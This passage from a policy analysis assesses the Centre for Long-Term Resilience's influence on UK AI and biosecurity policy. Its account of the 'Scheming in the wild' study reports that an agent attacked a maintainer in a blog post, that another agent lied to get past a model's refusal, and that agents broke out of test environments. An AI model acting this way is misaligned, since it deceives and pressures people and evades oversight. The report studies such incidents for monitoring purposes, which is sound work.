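| Independent audit of plans | An external advisory board on chemical, biological and radiological risks | Partial |
| £3 million prize for a tool to identify unknown pathogens | A national monitoring network, later to use metagenomics to find unknown threats | Same technology, different method |
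| Screening of all DNA orders, by law if necessary | No formal commitment to pursue regulation | Not adopted |

The Leadership Council is the most striking match, but the idea may be older than CLTR. Rose and colleagues trace it to a submission to a parliamentary inquiry in 2019. This seems to be the inquiry to which Nelson (2019) and others sent evidence from Oxford that September, two months before Mercer and Dannreuther registered their company. At a four-hour workshop, Nelson's group had narrowed 46 ideas to eight, discussed those in detail and endorsed four. If the council came out of this earlier work, CLTR's contribution was to keep promoting the idea until the government was ready to act on it. Such persistence can matter a good deal in policy, but its effect is almost impossible to measure.

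The government chose to coordinate departments through a new task force rather than put a single organisation in charge, and each goal still belonged to a lead department. Rose and colleagues were nonetheless pleased, because there was now a named minister and some outside scrutiny. They also saw the external board as an example of the three lines of defence that "Future Proof" had recommended. The government had thus accepted something close to this structure for biological threats, though it had not adopted it for risk as a whole.

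DNA screening was the most important omission. Rose and colleagues urged the government to commit formally to considering rules for companies that sell DNA and companies that make desktop DNA synthesis machines. They also wanted measurable targets for each of the 15 goals by September 2023.

The government advertised "unprecedented investment" of more than £1.5 billion a year in biosecurity, but also described this sum as its existing spending. Rose and colleagues could not tell whether any of it was new.

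In its press release, the government quoted Nelson in support of the strategy, alongside its chief scientific adviser and the head of the UK Health Security Agency. This shows that officials regarded CLTR as a credible outside voice, but not that CLTR had changed anything, since governments usually look for friendly quotations when they launch a policy. The biosecurity strategy is still the strongest case for CLTR's influence in this period, because CLTR had a documented role, its proposals were public two years in advance, and one of them reappeared under the same name.

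### The Bletchley summit and the influence of donors

In November 2023 the UK hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. TIME had reported in a profile before the summit that Whittlestone spent much of her time advising British officials on the technical details behind AI policy. By then she had also worked on papers about regulating "frontier AI", the most capable models, and about testing them for extreme risks, according to GovAI's *Jess Whittlestone*.

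She hoped the summit would move countries and companies beyond voluntary commitments, which she called "pinky promises". CLTR had access to officials before the summit, but it did not get what it wanted on this central point, because the declaration governments signed had no legal force.

By this time Whittlestone worried that extreme risks might be getting too much attention. She told TIME that British policymakers were neglecting broader harms, such as inequality, disinformation and the concentration of power, and encouraged officials to bring AI ethics specialists into the summit. She also wanted to avoid the conflicts of interest that affect AI safety researchers at AI companies.

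CLTR depended heavily on one donor, Tallinn, although it did not depend on those companies for salaries. Tallinn had also co-founded the Cambridge centre where five of the defence commentary's seven authors worked. An official who heard the same advice from CLTR and from Cambridge might have taken it for two independent opinions. A wealthy donor can shape policy this way without instructing anyone, by funding more advocates for some concerns than for others.

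There is no sign that Tallinn told CLTR what to recommend. Whittlestone's call for binding oversight of AI companies is also hard to explain as a favour to Tallinn, a former investor director of DeepMind. Ministers did not simply follow CLTR's recommendations either, as their handling of the Chief Risk Officer and DNA screening proposals shows.

The more reasonable concern is that the public can see only some of the conversations. Anyone can read what Ginns told Parliament and judge whether it was sensible. The comments on the Ministry of Defence's drafts were private, so outsiders have only the commenters' description of them and cannot compare the advice with the text it was meant to change.

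## CLTR and UK policy on AI and biosecurity, 2024 to 2026

None of the main AI proposals that CLTR has published since 2024 had become law by mid-November 2026, although ministers were working on measures close to some of them. On biosecurity, the government issued voluntary guidance on DNA screening, which falls short of the full coverage that "Future Proof" called for. Neither the AI minister's main statement on the government's plans nor the DNA guidance names CLTR, and the clearest sign of official approval is a research grant.

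The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) still works on both AI and biosecurity. It advertised for a biosecurity policy manager, with applications closing in January 2026, at a salary of £70,000 to £90,000 and with at least two days a week in its London office. Its most prominent figure on AI is Tommy Shaffer Shane, who was director of AI policy by September 2025 and wrote or co-wrote all three publications discussed here. In the first, he called for the government to find out when AI goes wrong, and in the second, for powers to act when it does. For the third, CLTR tried to find such incidents itself.

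### A national system for reporting AI incidents

In 2024 Shaffer Shane, in *AI incident reporting*, called on the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) to copy a practice from aviation and medicine, where authorities collect and investigate reports of things going wrong. News outlets had recorded over 10,000 AI safety incidents since 2014, but DSIT had no central, up-to-date picture of them. Shaffer Shane listed four kinds that it would probably miss:

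- failures of highly capable general-purpose models, including discrimination and agents that pursue the wrong goal
- errors in the government's own AI, such as wrongly stopping someone's benefits
- misuse, for example in disinformation or the development of biological weapons
- harm from AI companions, tutors and therapists that people have come to trust

The gap exists because the UK leaves most AI regulation to sector regulators. A medicines regulator may hear about a faulty diagnostic tool, but if a general-purpose model misleads lawyers, programmers and teachers in the same way, each regulator sees at most part of the problem.

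The proposal would start with public bodies reporting failures in their own AI, perhaps by extending a transparency standard they already used. DSIT would ask regulators and experts where the worst gaps were. It would also build a team to monitor, investigate and respond to incidents, possibly with a pilot database that could later take in reports from every regulator. The government's AI testing body, the AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute, or AISI), would use the reports in its risk assessments.

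An incident reporting system only covers failures that people notice and are willing to admit, and companies have reason to keep quiet about embarrassing ones. Starting with the public sector avoids this problem but doesn't solve it. Shaffer Shane also pointed out that many experts, the EU, and the American and Chinese governments already supported incident reporting. Their support is a good argument for such a system, but it makes it harder to credit CLTR if the UK adopts one.

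### Powers to act in an AI emergency

In late September 2025, CLTR published 34 proposals for the government's long-delayed AI bill, timing the release for the Labour Party's annual conference. Shaffer Shane told TIME that in a crisis, officials would rely on laws 20 or 50 years old and might pull levers that were "not really attached to anything".

Under CLTR's proposals, ministers could order AI companies to hand over information, direct their actions during an emergency and restrict access to a model. Companies would have to report serious security incidents. According to *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, Nathan Gevao's summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, CLTR modelled its framework on the UK's approach to biological security. The government would anticipate threats, prevent known ones, rehearse its response with AI companies and have the legal power to act quickly. CLTR also wanted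 the government to publish an AI Security Strategy as a counterpart to the Biological Security Strategy.

Suppose an AI agent starts interfering with a regional power network. Officials could require the developer to disclose what it knew about the fault and order it to cut off the agent's access to the model, whereas without such powers they could only request these steps.

The report's focus on emergency preparedness was a compromise for CLTR. In 2023 Whittlestone had wanted countries and companies to go beyond voluntary promises. Two years later Shaffer Shane told TIME that emergency preparedness meant accepting more dangerous models, more widely deployed, than one would ideally want. The approach was politically attractive because the UK could prepare for the consequences of AI without regulating the models themselves, which the Trump administration tended to treat as hostility to American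 business.

This is a sensible fallback, but it has a serious weakness. An order to restrict access works when a model runs on its developer's computers, but does little about an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Companies would also have to obey the order, and most of them are American or Chinese. Cheap measures such as exercises and agreed lines of communication with the companies would be useful in any case.

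### Counting AI systems that scheme

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) tried to detect incidents of scheming without help from governments or AI companies. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from what the developer or user intended. Earlier evidence came mostly from laboratory tests, and critics could object that the researchers had set up the behaviour. The CLTR team instead looked for transcripts and screenshots people had posted on X.

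AISI's Challenge Fund paid for the prototype and the report. The UK Government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* gives the fund's maximum grant as £200,000. That would cover roughly two years' pay, plus overheads, for one of the policy managers CLTR was advertising for. The grant is good evidence that officials thought the project worth doing. It also means CLTR has taken money from a part of the government it advises.

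The team collected posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 and filtered them in stages.

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Posts that mention AI and either scheming or a strong reaction, with an image or a link to a chat | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that a cheap AI model flagged as possibly relevant | 183,420 |
| Posts that a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored at least 5 out of 9 | 895 |
| Separate incidents, after merging posts about the same event | 698 |

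A score of 5 requires clear evidence of behaviour that looks misaligned or covert, but not necessarily both, with an innocent explanation less likely. Many of the 698 incidents are therefore what the team calls "scheming-related" but don't meet its definition of scheming. About three-quarters scored exactly 5, 30 scored 7 or more, and none scored 9.

The only incident to score 8 involved an agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post attacking him. In another case, a coding agent asked a second AI model for a transcript of a video. The model refused at first but complied when the agent claimed that the transcript was for people with hearing impairments.

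Most of the harm was minor or reversible, but exceptions included a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business and the deletion of a system that held two and a half years of students' work. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no catastrophic incidents, and they concede that incompetence may explain the worst cases better than scheming does.

Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Flagged posts rose only 1.7-fold, so growing discussion of scheming can explain at most part of the increase. The rest came from a rise in the share of flagged posts that reached a score of 5, from about 0.2% to 0.6%.

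The count could have risen without AI systems becoming more inclined to scheme. Several popular agent tools came out during those months. If people ran five times as many agents and each agent misbehaved as often as before, the count would also rise fivefold. To tell these explanations apart, the team would need the total number of interactions, which only the AI companies have. Users may also have become better at capturing evidence. X has many programmers and AI enthusiasts, so the sample probably contains too many coding agents and too few failures in places like hospitals or schools. The true number of incidents is almost certainly higher than 698.

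The scoring is a further source of doubt. On 52 test posts, the two human reviewers agreed with each other at 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, while Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with their consensus at 0.77. A consensus of two people is less erratic than either person alone and therefore easier to match, so the higher figure doesn't show that Claude scored better than a human. The team also chose this model because it did best of nine on those same posts, which tends to inflate the winner's score. Many of the incidents involved Claude models, so Claude was partly scoring the behaviour of its own model family.

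Some of these qualifications disappeared as the study spread. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), an entry in an international incident monitor, describes "nearly 700 real-world cases" but omits how tentative most of them were. The study is more useful as proof that such monitoring can work and as a source of cases to investigate. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database, which draws heavily on news reports, had captured only a small fraction of their incidents. This supports CLTR's 2024 argument for a dedicated reporting system.

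### No law on advanced AI, and a clause in another bill

The AI bill that CLTR hoped to shape had no published scope or consultation date in September 2025. A year later, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) still described a government that could not agree on how far its rules should go or which risks they should address. Ministers turned instead to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as health, energy and water. According to POST, Parliament's science and technology office, that bill was still in the Commons in May 2026. It had reached the Lords by October.

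On 12 October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the government was considering how to strengthen the bill against AI-enabled cyberattacks and loss of control. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) also announced work on how the government should respond when AI agents cause serious harm. Within days, ministers tabled a clause that would let them inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*.

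| CLTR's proposal | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Duty on companies to report serious AI incidents | Not law; ministers were considering how to identify and report near misses |
| Government capacity to investigate and respond to incidents | Response plans in development |
| Power to demand information from AI companies | Clause on inspection and testing before Parliament |
| Power to restrict access to a model | Not law; MPs listed it as a gap |
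| AI Security Strategy | Not among the plans Narayan announced, which included a National Cyber Action Plan |

In all of these cases, the evidence of CLTR's influence is that the government's work resembles CLTR's. CLTR had used the comparison with near misses in aviation only months before Narayan spoke of near misses, but safety specialists in many industries use it. Events also gave ministers other reasons to act. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, describes AI agents that had broken out of test environments and accessed government systems. A government facing such incidents would probably have started planning for them even without a think tank's advice. CLTR may still have made the work faster or better by preparing proposals in advance, but outsiders cannot tell whether it did.

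In a report published on 18 November, the committee's MPs listed ten gaps, including the lack of mandatory incident reporting, of a statutory right for the government to examine models, and of the power to halt their deployment. AISI is not a regulator and sees new models before release only if companies agree.

Narayan's statement confirms how fragile that arrangement is. AISI had more than 100 technical specialists and was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but ministers had spent weeks negotiating with AI companies and the American government to keep AISI's early access.

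The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, drew the opposite conclusion from the UK's dependence on foreign companies. He told the BBC in December that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models, according to Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*. This is a real risk if complying with a law would be more trouble for companies than the UK market is worth. The objection is weaker against a duty to report serious incidents, which would be a small burden and would not restrict what companies release. An emergency power to restrict access falls somewhere between a burdensome law and a reporting duty, because companies would have to plan for an order they might never face.

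### DNA screening becomes guidance

The government moved closer to what CLTR wanted on biosecurity. In 2023 it had made no formal commitment to regulate companies that sell custom DNA, which Rose and colleagues at CLTR criticised. In October 2024 it published DSIT's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024), which covers DNA, RNA and the desktop machines that make them.

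Suppliers should carry out two checks. The first is on the customer, who should give a name, an address, the purpose of the order and at least one other piece of evidence, such as a publication record or the name of a biosafety officer. Suppliers should ask for updated details at least every 18 months.

The second check is on the sequence. For any order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, software compares each stretch of 50 with known sequences and finds the closest match. It can also translate the DNA into protein and compare stretches of 16 amino acids, the units of a protein. DNA has two strands, and a cell can read each from three starting points, so the software tries all six readings. The supplier follows up if the closest match is a regulated pathogen or toxin, but the order passes if a harmless organism has the same sequence. This rule reduces false alarms, because dangerous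 and harmless microbes share many genes.

For the most tightly controlled pathogens, customers must prove they have notified the Home Office or obtained a licence. A supplier that still has doubts should refuse the order and tell the Metropolitan Police. Suppliers should keep records for three years. Makers of desktop machines should check their buyers, build screening into the machines and track any that change hands. Customers should cooperate with the checks, record their own orders of dangerous sequences and report any transfer of a machine.

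Some of the customers' duties were already law, but the guidance created no new legal duty for suppliers to screen. This matters because a malicious buyer needs only one supplier that doesn't check. *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, a 2026 American opinion piece in The Scientist, warns that screening can also fail because AI can redesign a sequence so that it keeps a dangerous function but no longer resembles anything in the databases. It proposes compulsory screening and better software. A bill in the US Congress would require suppliers to screen.

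In the UK, DSIT commissioned the research institute RAND Europe to survey suppliers and users on how far they had adopted the guidance and what obstacles they faced. The stated aim is to inform "supportive policy development", which leaves open whether the guidance will become mandatory.

CLTR's documented role is advocacy, in "Future Proof" and in its response to the 2023 Biological Security Strategy. The DNA screening guidance came 16 months after that response. DSIT presents the guidance as a contribution to the strategy, in which the government had promised to prevent the misuse of engineering biology. It plans to update the guidance with the UK Biosecurity Leadership Council, whose name matches a proposal in "Future Proof". At least two of the 2023 commitments had therefore produced something concrete. But biosecurity researchers in several countries had been concerned about DNA screening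 for years, and an American bill on the same subject suggests that the idea could have reached legislators without CLTR.

### Resilience plans and the missing Chief Risk Officer

The government followed its 2022 framework with a Resilience Action Plan in 2025. In July 2026 MLex, a regulatory news service, reported on a government paper that reviewed progress a year later. Officials had become more worried about cyberattacks because advanced AI was making them faster and larger, and they planned a National Cyber Action Plan in response. The National Cyber Security Centre had classed 204 of 429 recent cyber incidents as nationally significant. Ginns and Dannreuther had asked in 2022 for resilience policy to pay more attention to AI, and it now does, mainly as a matter of cybersecurity.

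The closest equivalent to CLTR's proposed Chief Risk Officer in Narayan's statement is an AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance, which reports directly to the Prime Minister. This is a clearer reporting line than the resilience director had in 2023, with two superiors. But the taskforce covers only AI, and it both promotes growth and manages risk, roles that the three lines of defence would have kept separate. The MPs' committee was still asking for something similar in November 2026, when it listed independent verification of AI companies' safety claims among the ten gaps.
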